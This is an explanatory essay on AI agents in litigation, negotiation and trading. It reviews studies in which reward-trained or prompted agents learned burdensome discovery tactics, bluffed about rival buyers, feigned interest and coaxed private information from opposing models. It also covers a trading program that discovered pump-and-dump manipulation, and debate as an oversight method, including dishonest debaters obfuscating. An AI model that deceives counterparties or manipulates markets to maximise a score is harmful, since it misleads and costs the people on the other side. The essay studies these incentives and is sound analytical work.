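Badhe presents such tactics as emergent, but the network's reward paid for them directly. At each step the network earned

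0.20 × (increase in the opponent's burden) − 0.01 × (increase in its own costs) − 0.01 × (increase in its own burden),

with a bonus of 5 at the end for a win as plaintiff. Adding 25 units to the opponent's burden was therefore worth as much as winning the case. The experiment shows that programs will find burdensome tactics when someone rewards burden. It does not show whether a reward for winning alone would lead to the same place.

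GPT-4o's behaviour may be more worrying, because it had no training on results in this game. Badhe calculated an "exploit score" from the opponent's extra costs and burden, pressure to settle in weak cases, and compliance with the rules. As plaintiff, GPT-4o averaged 15.8 and the trained network 1.3. The size of the gap means little, because the score includes the ratio of the opponent's fees to the player's own, which can become huge when the player spends almost nothing. But GPT-4o did apply the pressure. It helps explain this that its instructions described it as an assistant for adversarial litigation strategy and gave a bankruptcy filing as an example of a good move for a player who wants delay. Instructions like these can introduce an improper tactic even when training hasn't.

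Some of the results conflict. The network had the highest overall win rate, but when Badhe compared every pair of players, it had an advantage only over the hand-written rules it had practised against. Badhe also states that stricter sanctions reliably reduced exploit scores, yet the average score barely changed, from 24.6 under the mildest sanctions to 25.7 under the harshest. Badhe acknowledges that nobody has checked the findings against real cases and that the simulated judge never adapts. A real judge might well stop a trick after seeing it repeatedly.

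In *AgentCourt* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2024), two AI lawyers argued 1,000 civil cases before an AI judge. The lawyers and the judge were all built on GPT-4o-mini, and the cases were based on real ones from Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. After each case, the lawyers made notes on the relevant law, the facts, and which arguments had worked, including anything they could learn from the other side's strategy. They consulted these notes in later cases, while the underlying model stayed the same.

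On 124 multiple-choice questions about courtroom exchanges, the notes raised the model's accuracy from 52.4 to 64.5 per cent, close to the larger GPT-4o's 66.1 per cent. A version that could only search a database of cases reached 58.1 per cent, eight fewer correct answers than with the notes, so the practice in court helped modestly. In practising lawyers' assessments of 40 simulated cases, the experienced lawyer agent beat GPT-4o on professional knowledge 75 per cent of the time.

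Those tests measure how well the agent argues, not whether it wins before a real judge. Chen and colleagues also describe one contract dispute in which the experienced agent argued each side in turn against a beginner. It won $27,509.40 as plaintiff and defeated every claim as defendant. They offer this as evidence of balanced ability, but it also means the simulated judge decided the same dispute in opposite ways, apparently favoring the better-prepared lawyer each time. With only one pair of trials, though, this could have been chance.

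### Predicting and profiling judges

Suttle and Lillis tested on a larger scale how much an advocate's skill affects an AI judge's decision. They took 15 appeals that had divided the real judges, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four AI models wrote 1,200 arguments in all, covering both sides, and 20 AI judges (some of them the same model with different settings) chose between opposing arguments. Because each advocate appeared on either side at random, each would have won about half the time before a judge that ignored the quality of the arguments. The strongest advocate beat the weakest from 63 to over 90 per cent of the time, depending on the judge.

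Some of that may be legitimate, since a better advocate may find better legal points. To check, Suttle and Lillis pitted an advocate that had read a summary of the arguments from the real case against the same model without the summary. Across two advocates and four judges, the version with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin, so legal substance mattered somewhat. But the judges were also swayed by the order in which the two sides appeared, which should not matter. Reversing it changed the winner in 11 to 58 per cent of trials. A system trained to win before one of these judges could learn to exploit such quirks without making better legal arguments.

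For human judges, the equivalent is a statistical profile of past decisions. *Profiling of judges* (Shefet, 2020) describes such profiles as attempts to identify a judge's personal preferences and perhaps bias. A lawyer could learn from a profile that a judge rarely grants a certain kind of motion, and use that to choose between a narrow and a broad brief. The profile models the judge, and whether it leads to improper influence depends on how the lawyer uses it.

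France restricted the modelling itself. Article 33 of its March 2019 justice reform law, now part of article L. 111-13 of the *Code de l'organisation judiciaire* (2024), forbids anyone to reuse data that identify judges or court registry staff if the purpose or effect is to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how they do their work. An earlier amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, used nearly the same words. Article L. 111-13 refers to the criminal code for penalties, and JURIST's *New France law bans use of analytics to determine judge behavior* (2019) reported a prison term of five years.

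The ban is narrower than some headlines suggested. It allows predictions of how courts in general will decide a type of case, and it protects only judges and registry staff from profiling, not opposing lawyers. A barrister who has appeared before the same judge for twenty years may also keep using what she remembers.

Legal Futures reported in *French law banning naming of judges "will not stop analytics"* that the official reason for the ban was that profiling could undermine the proper functioning of justice. Critics suspected that law firms would keep giving clients such information in confidence. In *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, pommedeterresautee, who worked on the French legal analysis tool SupraLegem, reports that judges' names did not improve the tool's model. If that holds more widely, the ban barely reduces the accuracy of such tools, but one developer's experience is weak evidence.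 The judges' union USM (2025) wants to go further by removing the names of all judges and clerks from published decisions, which would keep the data from profilers rather than rely on them to obey the ban.

### What an advocate may not do

Elsewhere the law mostly leaves lawyers free to predict and to persuade, but restricts the means they use. The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, on which most American states base their own, include a duty of candour. Under Rule 3.3, a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to a court, and must reveal any binding legal authority she knows to be directly against her client if the other side hasn't cited it. The duty to reveal such authority limits how much she can gain from a weak opponent.

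Rule 3.5 generally prohibits private communication with the judge about a case. An advocate may try to change the judge's mind, but the other side must be able to see the attempt and answer it.

Sanctions rules address tactics like those in LegalSim. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made reasonable inquiries, that its legal claims have a serious basis, and that its purpose is not to harass, delay or needlessly raise litigation costs. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed, and at first defended, a document citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Document requests fall under Rule 26(g) instead, which also bans improper purposes and prohibits unreasonable or unduly burdensome requests.

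That addition matters for AI. It is hard to find a purpose in a program that requests documents only because such requests earned reward in training, and the lawyer who signs its work may not know that the requests scored well because they burdened the opponent. She can still see how many documents a request demands and compare the cost of producing them with what is at stake. But a series of requests that each look reasonable could also pass that inspection, and the recorded game in LegalSim followed this pattern.

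### Persuasion by true argument

Even a perfectly honest brief influences the judge in the sense used here, because its author chooses the words for their effect on what the judge does. People disagree about whether this kind of influence is worrying.

The case that it is harmless starts with the judge, who has invited both sides to change her mind. As Suttle and Lillis point out, a judge whom nobody can persuade cannot give a fair hearing. She can check a true argument and remains free to reject it, and a good one may well lead her to a better decision. An AI that wins only by such arguments resembles a gifted barrister, and legal systems have long tolerated gifted barristers.

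The opposite view is that true statements can mislead, because the advocate chooses which ones to include. Suppose courts in other states have considered a question ten times, and four of the decisions favour the client. A brief that discusses only those four may be accurate in every sentence. Rule 3.3 doesn't require the lawyer to mention the other six, since they don't bind this court. The judge depends on the opponent to bring them up, and if the opponent is weak, the judge may decide the case on a one-sided account. An AI could take this kind of selection much further than a human lawyer, by testing thousands of accurate drafts and keeping the one whose emphasis and order best suit a particular judge's habits.

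Each view seems right in some cases, depending largely on whether the other side can answer. Truthful advocacy is fairly safe when a capable opponent will supply what the brief leaves out. It becomes more dangerous the more the advocate's success depends on the opponent failing to do so. In the earlier example, the narrow brief loses only five percentage points to a strong reply, while the broad brief loses 35. A system that relies on broad briefs therefore has seven times as much to gain from keeping the opponent weak, even if everything it writes is true.

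### Debate between AIs

AI safety researchers have tried to use adversarial procedure by guaranteeing a capable opponent. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two copies of an AI to argue for different answers to a question in front of a human judge. The judge's verdict is the reward, so one side's gain is the other's loss. The method is meant for questions that people can't answer reliably by themselves, and it rests on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

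A long calculation shows why this might work. One debater claims that a calculation of a million steps gives a certain result, and states the value it had reached halfway. If the other debater disagrees, she says which half contains a mistake, and they repeat the process on that half. After about 20 rounds they are arguing over a single step, which the judge can check. Complexity theory classifies problems by the time or memory they require. In its terms, a judge with limited time can verify answers to problems in the class NP with one adviser, and can settle every problem in the class PSPACE with two debaters who play perfectly. Researchers believe PSPACE is far larger than NP.

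The original experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only a few pixels of each image, and the debaters, who saw the whole image, took turns revealing pixels to support their answers. The judge's accuracy was 59.4 per cent with six randomly chosen pixels and 88.9 per cent with six chosen by the debaters. However, the debaters could only reveal actual pixels, while people arguing in words can make false statements.

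Later experiments used language. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that reading short arguments for two competing answers did not help people answer questions about a text they had no time to read properly. Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, let human debaters quote from a story that the judges could not see. Judges answered correctly 84 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 74 per cent after hearing a single expert who might be arguing for a wrong answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges answered correctly 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when they heard no arguments. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate.

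These successes depend partly on the debaters having a text that the judge can't read. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) found that debate consistently did better than a single adviser, but when the debaters had no extra information, debate did not reliably beat having the judge answer alone.

Debate has a weakness that resembles the document requests in LegalSim. A dishonest debater can make an argument so long and tangled that the honest one knows it is wrong somewhere but can't find the mistake in a reasonable time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) designed a procedure to prevent this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One AI breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true instead of having to find the flaw. They prove that an honest debater can then win without using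 much more computation than its opponent, but the proof assumes that small changes in those estimates don't change the final answer much. Many real arguments may not meet that condition.

The experiment by Suttle and Lillis suggests that the choice of judge also needs care. In a set-up resembling a one-round debate, some of the smaller models seemed hard to persuade simply because they couldn't tell the stronger argument from the weaker. The same models changed their decisions very easily when given arguments for only one side. A large model such as GPT-5.1 mostly kept to its decision in both settings, but reversing the order of the two sides still changed it in 14 to 17 per cent of trials. Real appeal judges had split on these cases, so nobody can say how often the winning side was right. Two people negotiating a price don't have even a fallible judge to decide between them.

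## Negotiation: the same item, the same buyer and a different price

A negotiation produces a deal only if both sides accept it, so the outcome depends heavily on what each would do without one. A bicycle seller may know a shop that would pay $30, while a buyer may have seen a similar bicycle for $60. Negotiation researchers call this fallback a BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement. It largely determines a person's reservation price, the limit beyond which they would walk away. If the seller's limit is $30 and the buyer's is $60, both gain from any price in between, but every extra dollar for one is a dollar less for the other. Each therefore has reason to hide their own limit and guess the other's.

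### One offer, with and without a lie

Suppose a seller has one item, which her wholesaler would take back for $30, so selling it costs her that $30. She can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. She thinks the buyer's limit is equally likely to fall anywhere between $40 and $80. A price p in that range sells with probability (80 − p)/40, so her expected profit is

(p − 30)(80 − p)/40.

The best price is $55. At that price the item sells five times in eight and earns $15.60 on average. If buyers' limits instead run from $40 to $60, the expected profit is (p − 30)(60 − p)/20 and the best price is $45, which earns $11.25. Asking $55 would then earn only $6.25, because three buyers in four would refuse. The item and its cost are the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from the offer alone whether $55 is a good price.

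As in the sealed auction, the seller has to model the other side but doesn't have to influence it. Her price affects whether a buyer says yes, but not the most the buyer is willing to pay.

Now suppose she falsely adds that someone else has already made her an offer, and buyers who hear this become willing to pay $5 more. Their limits now run from $45 to $85. The best price rises to $57.50 and the expected profit to $18.90. The extra $3.30 comes entirely from the lie, and one buyer in eight now pays more than they would have agreed to without it. A system that scores offers by expected profit will rank the dishonest offer first, because it counts a dollar earned by lying the same as a dollar earned by good pricing. The lie would no longer raise expected profit if buyers caught it and walked away more than about 17 per cent of the time, but that depends on the buyers, because the objective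 has no penalty for lying itself.

The seller could also look for a real second buyer. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that people hurry negotiations because their time is scarce, whereas an AI agent can start months early and bargain with many people at once. If the seller could turn to a second buyer from the same $40–$80 range whenever the first refused, she should ask the first for about $63. Her expected profit would be $23, more than she made by lying to a single buyer. However, lying to both buyers would raise it to about $27, so a better fallback doesn't remove the incentive to lie.

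### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI models did all the bargaining over real goods. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco and gave each a budget of $100. Its model Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting the employees again.

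Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants didn't know about this difference, or which version was real, until they had answered a survey. The real version was one of the all-Opus markets. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met and swapped the goods.

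In the mixed markets, people with Opus agents completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents. Anthropic also compared the prices of 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. An Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12, so these differences are large. Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but those averages may cover different goods, so the $2.45 is a better estimate of how much more a buyer pays when using a weaker agent. Anthropic acknowledges that even this estimate could be too high, because the deals were not randomly assigned and Opus agents may have been better at finding promising ones.

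The same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. In the $65 sale, the seller's agent asked for $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they split the difference. The buyer's agent had already announced that it had up to $100 to spend. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 through Opus and $35 through Haiku. Opus asked for $60 and several buyers bid the price up, while Haiku asked for $40 and let a buyer talk it down.

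These two cases suggest that some of Opus's advantage came from asking a better opening price, which requires a good estimate of what buyers will pay. The average price effects don't separate the contribution of the opening price from that of persuasion.

The participants barely noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their overall results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents might not realise they are worse off. The ranking is weak evidence for this, because with only 28 people, the preference for Opus would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had shared it. The fairness ratings are stronger evidence. If they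 are typical, customers' complaints won't show that one side's agent keeps negotiating better deals than the other's.

Some participants had asked for tough bargaining, including one who told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Such instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Sellers who gave them got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because their asking prices were higher. After adjusting for asking price, the difference was about $1 and no longer significant.

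The experiment was a pilot among volunteers who worked together, and one of them asked his agent to be nice because he would be trading with colleagues. Anthropic says it didn't make the market especially competitive, and that agents working for companies might face very different incentives. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that stronger agents also had an advantage in retail price negotiations, where buyers with weaker agents tended to pay about 2 per cent more than when the two agents were equally capable.

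### A tournament of negotiators

Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues tested the effect of instructions on a much larger scale in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025). They invited people to write instructions for a negotiating agent, then had the agents bargain with one another. The first version of the paper reported 253 participants and about 120,000 negotiations. The fuller version has 278 participants and 180,098 negotiations. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) announced its publication in the journal PNAS.

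Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. In a preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over a used table. In the final, 197 agents each negotiated with every other agent, in both roles, over a used chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. The contracts covered several issues, so both sides could gain by giving way on the ones that mattered less to them. Another AI model, GPT-4.5, rated how strongly each set of instructions emphasised warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (firmness and pressing one's own interests).

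Warm agents reached agreement more often and earned more across all their negotiations. But when Vaccaro and colleagues counted only the contract negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, while dominant agents earned more. A hypothetical case shows how both can be true. An agent that closes 80 per cent of its negotiations for an average gain of $30 earns $24 per attempt, while one that closes 60 per cent for an average of $36 earns $21.60. The take-it-or-leave-it seller faces the same trade-off. Asking $65 instead of $55 would bring her $10 more per sale but lower her expected profit to $13.10.

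Warm agents may have closed difficult deals that colder agents lost, and those deals may have offered less to gain, so it doesn't follow that they gave too much away.

MIT Sloan describes an agent called The Art of the Deal, whose instructions were to win by ruthless tactics and disregard fairness. Other agents often walked away from it. An agent called Therapist 2.0 did better. Its instructions were to build rapport like a therapist, then use everything it learned by listening to get as much as possible out of the deal. Its warmth counts as influence in the sense used here, because the designer chose it for its effect on the other side. Whether that influence harms anyone depends on how the agent uses the trust it gains.

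Warmth may also matter less when one side has very poor alternatives. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh quotes the negotiation researcher Jared Curhan, one of the organisers, as saying that such a party may keep negotiating even when the other side treats it coldly.

After seeing their results from the preliminary round, participants on average made their agents less warm and more dominant. Agents in that round negotiated only over price, where dominance helps an agent claim value, so the feedback may have prepared people poorly for the contracts. Some entrants also gained by manipulating the opposing language model into revealing private information.

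The tournament and Project Deal seem to give conflicting results on how much instructions matter. In the tournament's preliminary round, the worst agent gained an average of $3.46 and the best $61.29, although all of them used the same model. Differences in set-up help explain the conflict. Vaccaro and colleagues told the model to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to base all its behaviour on the participant's text, which was often detailed. Anthropic's agents in Project Deal had a few remarks from a short interview and could rely on what they already knew.

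Two features of the tournament probably favoured warmth. The overall ranking rewarded agents for leaving a good impression on the other agent, as well as for the terms of the deal. The agents also ran on a model that follows instructions readily, and other models might respond differently to friendliness. On the other hand, the agents carried no memory of earlier deals into later ones, so they couldn't build a reputation, and a successful lie had no later consequences.

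### How negotiating programs learned to bluff

In an early experiment, deception emerged from a score that didn't include it. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) used a game in which two players divide a small pile of books, hats and balls. The whole pile is worth 10 points to each player, but they value the items differently and can't see each other's values. If they fail to agree, both score zero.

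Lewis and colleagues first trained a program to imitate 5,808 conversations between people playing the game. They then tried two ways of making it pursue points. In outcome-based training, the program bargained against a fixed copy of the imitator, with its own score as the reward. The other method, rollouts, added no further training. Before each turn, the program drafted ten possible messages, simulated how the conversation might continue after each, and sent the one with the highest predicted score.

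Against people who thought they were bargaining with another person, the programs did as follows:

| Program | Its average score | The person's average score | Share of negotiations with a deal | Its score when they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| Outcome-based training | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| Rollouts | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
| Both | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

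With people, the program that combined both methods got far better terms than the imitator did, but it lost so many deals that its overall average was slightly lower. Against the imitator, which it had practised on, it won by 8.3 points to 4.2. Like the trained network in LegalSim, it had become good at beating a particular compliant opponent, and people were less willing to accept its terms.

Lewis and colleagues also found that agents sometimes feigned interest, asking for an item that was worth nothing to them and later "conceding" it in return for something they wanted. Nobody had programmed this trick, which works by changing what the other player believes. An agent that values a ball at 8 points and the hats at zero would have nothing to trade if it said so, but by pretending to want the hats it can offer to give them up for the ball.

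Deception can arise without outcome-based training. Lewis and colleagues note that a model that imitates mostly honest people is unlikely to produce a deceptive message, but such a message can still have a high expected score. If one appears among the ten drafts, the system may select it using rollouts, much as Cicero selected among its draft messages in Diplomacy.

Researchers still train on the same kind of reward. *IB-RL* (2026) tells a model playing this game that its reward depends only on its own points. *EvoEmo* (2025) uses an evolutionary method to select agents for payoffs such as the final sale price, and reports that psychological pressure and mild deception were often easy for this process to find. Its example of a useful white lie is "another interested buyer", the same bluff that earned the seller $3.30.

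Training on outcomes can also correct weaknesses. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes untrained agents that gave in to bad offers within a few turns, revealed their price limits, or exceeded their budgets to get a deal. The paper's buyer agent, trained on measured results, first learned anchoring, which means opening with a number that pulls the other side's later offers towards it. Anchoring influences the seller but need not involve a false statement, and human bargainers do it routinely.

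A model may mislead even when its instructions don't ask it to. In an example from *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), where both agents are Claude Sonnet 4.6, the seller would accept $1.29 but offers $1.95 as a "fair price" to a buyer who doesn't know that limit. This is harder to classify than an invented rival, since people disagree about what a fair price is. *Evolving Deception* (2026) found that bidding agents usually deceived without being told they could. Explicit permission made GPT-5's messages more deceptive but didn't improve its success in single-round bidding. In longer exchanges, one group of strong models won 80 per cent of the time when their instructions didn't mention deception and 66 per cent when the instructions allowed it. Lying more is not always a better strategy, but an agent that maximised wins perfectly would still tell the lies that worked.

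Developers who want to know how honest a model is in negotiation need to measure honesty separately from the deal. *PieArena* (2026) reports that GPT-5 matched or beat trained business-school students at negotiation, and that models differed in how much they deceived, which scores based only on the deal did not show. By contrast, ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League*, a programming contest, explicitly rewards agents for deceiving their opponents as well as for the agreements they reach.

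### An offer or a plan that a person carries out

A more cautious system could draft the seller's offer and leave her to send it. An output-directed score can cover most of the offer by checking whether it describes the item accurately, states the terms clearly and makes no false claims. It can't cover the price, which depends on the buyers. However, the system could calculate a price from an estimate of buyers' limits that it treats as fixed. This would give the seller the honest $15.60, which is $3.30 less than she would get from a system free to bluff. A wrong estimate could cost her more. If limits really run from $40 to $60, asking $55 instead of $45 loses her $5.

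Some evidence suggests that calculation can contribute a lot to success in bargaining. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several language models and purpose-built Bayesian agents, which revise probabilities as evidence comes in. The Bayesian agents gained the most, although others often rejected their aggressive proposals. The agents needed good estimates to make those proposals, but the result doesn't show whether they also changed how others played.

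The rule against false claims is practical because a checker can compare the draft with the seller's own records. If the records contain no rival offer, the draft can't mention one. A checker that knows how much the client values each item could also catch feigned interest, even though the other side can't. Calling $1.95 a fair price would probably pass the check, and so would withholding information. Shahidi and colleagues expect consumers' agents to withhold some information to get better prices, and a negotiator who had to disclose her limit would usually have to settle for it.

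For a longer negotiation, the system could write a plan for the seller to carry out, with an opening price, a lowest acceptable price and a list of concessions. In the bicycle sale, a plan to ask for $75 and accept $65 would have produced the same result. The overall winner of the MIT tournament owed much of its success to preparation. According to MIT Sloan, its instructions had it work out its objectives, the importance of each issue and the point at which it would walk away before bargaining began. A person could use that analysis in her own negotiation and keep the final say. Having the final say might have helped the buyer in one of Stanford HAI's examples, who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone but whose agent agreed to pay $900.

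But human control doesn't make the plan output-directed. If the system chose the plan because it expected that plan to get the highest price, the plan may include a false claim about another buyer, and the seller would be lying if she used it. She can strike out the claim because she knows it is false, but she is less likely to question advice to flatter this buyer, or to wait until he is desperate, if the system forecasts a good price.

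Plans are also harder to write when a negotiation covers more issues. In the MIT tournament, negotiations over the table averaged about 7 messages, while those over the rental contract averaged 20. A plan for the rental would need instructions for many possible replies, or the seller would have to keep coming back for advice. That takes time, and saving time is much of the reason people use an agent. None of these experiments compared an agent with a person following the agent's plan, so how much the safer arrangement loses in a complex negotiation is still unknown. The loss looks small when only the price is negotiated, provided the forecast is good and the offer doesn't change what buyers are willing to pay. In financial markets, a large order can change the price by itself.

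## Trading: the same profit goal learned on fixed prices and on prices that react

A person who buys ten shares of a large company pays the quoted price and other traders don't react, but a pension fund that wants ten million shares pushes the price up while it is still buying. In a simulated market, a researcher can give a program one goal, profit, and compare what it learns when other traders respond to its trades with what it learns when they can't. That comparison would be hard to arrange in a lawsuit or a negotiation.

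### How an order moves the price

Suppose sellers on an exchange are offering 100 shares at $10.00, 200 at $10.01 and 300 at $10.02. A buyer of 50 shares pays $10.00 each, but a buyer of 600 must accept every offer and pays an average of about $10.013. Market impact is the change in price that a trader's own orders cause.

Part of the impact is temporary. New sellers soon replace the offers the buyer used up, so the extra 1.3 cents a share is the cost of buying in a hurry. Another part can be permanent, because other traders may take a large purchase as a sign that the buyer knows something and raise their own prices. The person buying 50 shares can ignore both parts, but the fund can't, because permanent impact makes its remaining purchases more expensive. Permanent impact also raises the price of the shares the fund already owns, which is useful if the fund can sell them before the price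 falls again.

Developers usually test a trading program by backtesting, which means calculating what it would have earned at recorded prices. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (2019) describes two faults in simple backtests. These backtests let the program trade at the last recorded price or at the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell, although a real buyer pays what the seller is asking. They also assume that the program's trades would not have changed later prices. Some developers correct for this second fault by adding a formula for market impact.

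Others replace the record with simulated traders who can react. *ABIDES* (2019) describes such a simulation, in which one trader placed a single large order at 10 a.m. on a simulated 30 September 2008. Prices moved clearly, and larger orders moved them further, even though the other traders tended to pull prices back towards their historical levels.

### One goal in two markets

The second fault of backtesting is also a safeguard, because a program can't learn that moving the price is profitable if its trades never move the price. Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, tested this by training the same learner with and without market impact.

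The simulated market had one stock, with a true value of 10,000, and 900 traders who took turns placing orders for one share. Each trader predicted the stock's return, r, from its value, its recent trend and random noise:

r = [w₁ · log(value / price) + w₂ · log(price / earlier price) + w₃ · noise] / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃).

Mizuta drew each trader's weights at random, from 0 to 1 for value and noise but from 0 to 100 for the trend, so most of the traders were strong trend-followers. After a 1 per cent rise that left the price 1 per cent above the stock's value, a trader with average weights would expect a further rise of nearly 1 per cent.

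The learner was a genetic algorithm. It started with 10,000 random lists of 800 actions, where each action was to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. It ran each list through the market. After ranking the lists by profit, it kept the best 400, replaced many of the others with combinations of those 400, and altered some actions at random. Mizuta repeated this for 1,500 generations, or 15 million simulated runs, and examined the most profitable list.

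When the program's trades did not affect prices, the best list tended to buy while the price was below 10,000. This is ordinary value investing, although the scoring rule encouraged it by valuing each share left at the end at 10,000.

When prices reacted, the best list began with heavy buying, which pushed the price up. The trend-followers then kept the price rising with little further buying from the program, even though the price was already above the stock's value. Around the middle of the run, the program sold shares for more than it had paid. Traders call this a pump and dump, and Mizuta classes it as market manipulation. The score had no term for manipulation, and the goal was the same in both markets.

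The winning list was a fixed sequence of actions that contained no model of the other traders and didn't depend on the current price. It survived selection because of its effect on the other traders, like the bidding program that made jump bids in the open auctions.

The experiment also complicates the distinction between goals about outputs and goals about the world. The score on fixed prices is about outputs, because a list of trades and a file of prices determine it completely. The score on reactive prices is also computed before anyone makes a real trade, but it rewards influence because the simulated traders stand in for real ones. Poker programs learned to bluff in a similar way, by playing against themselves. A developer therefore has to check whether the score depends on anyone's response to the output, even a simulated one.

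Mizuta ran the whole procedure only once, which shows that manipulation can emerge but not how often. The trend-followers were unusually easy to lead. Every run within the procedure used the same random numbers, so the other traders behaved identically except where the program's trades affected them. Mizuta explains that the winner could not be tested in an unfamiliar market because it was a fixed list of trades, with no strategy to carry over. The experiment therefore does not show whether a program could manipulate traders it had not practised on, as a real trading program would have to.

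### A round trip that pays only if prices react

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, studied a simpler market, in which a formula takes the place of the other traders. Let v_t be the amount a trader buys at step t, with a negative number for a sale. Her trade changes the market price from S_(t−1) to

S_t = S_(t−1) + f(v_t) + noise.

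The permanent impact f(v) equals θ·|v|^δ for a purchase and −θ·|v|^δ for a sale. She pays or receives S_(t−1) + κ·v_t per unit, so κ sets the temporary impact. When δ is less than 1, doubling an order less than doubles its effect on the market price. Studies of real markets often find this relationship for individual trades.

A round trip is a series of trades that begins and ends with no holdings. The market allows *dynamic arbitrage* if some round trip makes money on average purely because of how it moves the price. Over T steps, the expected profit is

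E = −Σ f(v_t)·(v_(t+1) + … + v_T) − κ·Σ v_t².

The first sum runs over every step except the last. It multiplies each trade's lasting effect on the price by the trader's net purchases afterwards, so raising the price earns her money if she later sells more than she buys. The second sum is the cost of temporary impact.

Tsaknaki and colleagues used θ = 0.0001, κ = 0.0003, δ = 0.1 and 21 steps. Suppose the trader buys 0.1 units in each of the first 20 steps and sells all 2 units in the last. Each purchase raises the price by 0.0001 × 0.1^0.1, or about 0.000079. She holds 0.1 units after the first purchase, 0.2 after the second, and so on up to 2, and these holdings add up to 21. Her gain from the first part of the formula is therefore 0.000079 × 21, or about 0.00167. Temporary impact costs her 0.0003 × (20 × 0.1² + 2²) = 0.00126. Her expected profit is the difference, about 0.0004.

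Now suppose she tests the same trades in a backtest where prices don't react but which still charges her for temporary impact. The first part of the formula is zero, and she loses about 0.0013. A program that ranked trades by expected profit would therefore prefer this round trip to doing nothing when prices react, and reject it when they don't.

The profit comes from the shape of f. The final sale is 20 times as large as each purchase but moves the price only about 1.35 times as far, so the purchases raise the price much more per share than the sale lowers it. If impact were proportional to size (δ = 1), the formula would reduce to (θ/2 − κ)·Σ v_t², which is negative for every round trip at these values. The profit also depends on the size of the trades. If she doubled them all, the temporary cost would quadruple and she would lose about 0.0015.

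Tsaknaki and colleagues wanted to know whether a program could find such strategies from limited experience. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour towards those that earn more reward. It had 500 practice episodes and saw only its holdings, the time and the price. They compared it with planners that knew the correct formulas and calculated the best round trip, using either the true values of θ, κ and δ or estimates from past orders. Average profits over 1,000 test runs were as follows, with volatility measuring the random price movement at each step:

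| Volatility | Reinforcement learning | Planner, 500 past orders | Planner, 5,000 past orders | Planner, true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0020 | 0.0005 | −0.1071 | 0.0013 | 0.0023 |
| 0.0030 | 0.0005 | −0.2562 | 0.0001 | 0.0025 |
| 0.0168 | 0.0011 | −0.5942 | −0.4082 | 0.0048 |

The learner's profits were statistically significant at the two lower volatilities but not at the highest, where even the planner with the true values had no significant profit. Gains are harder to detect when prices are more volatile. In the earlier round trip, random price movements at the middle volatility give the result a standard deviation of about 0.016, roughly 40 times the expected gain. The trader would need about 6,200 round trips before her average gain was likely to be twice its standard error. At the highest volatility, she would need about 195,000.

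Volatility thus offers some protection against a program that learns by trading with real money, but much less against one that learns in a simulator, where it can practice many times without risking money. Mizuta's algorithm had 15 million runs, and every run used the same random numbers, so noise couldn't hide the benefit of moving the price.

Having the right formulas did not help the planner much when its estimates were poor. With only 500 past orders, it lost heavily at every volatility level. With 5,000, it beat the learner at the lowest level. At the middle level it earned almost nothing, and its result differed significantly from zero in only 5 of 100 repetitions, about what chance would produce.

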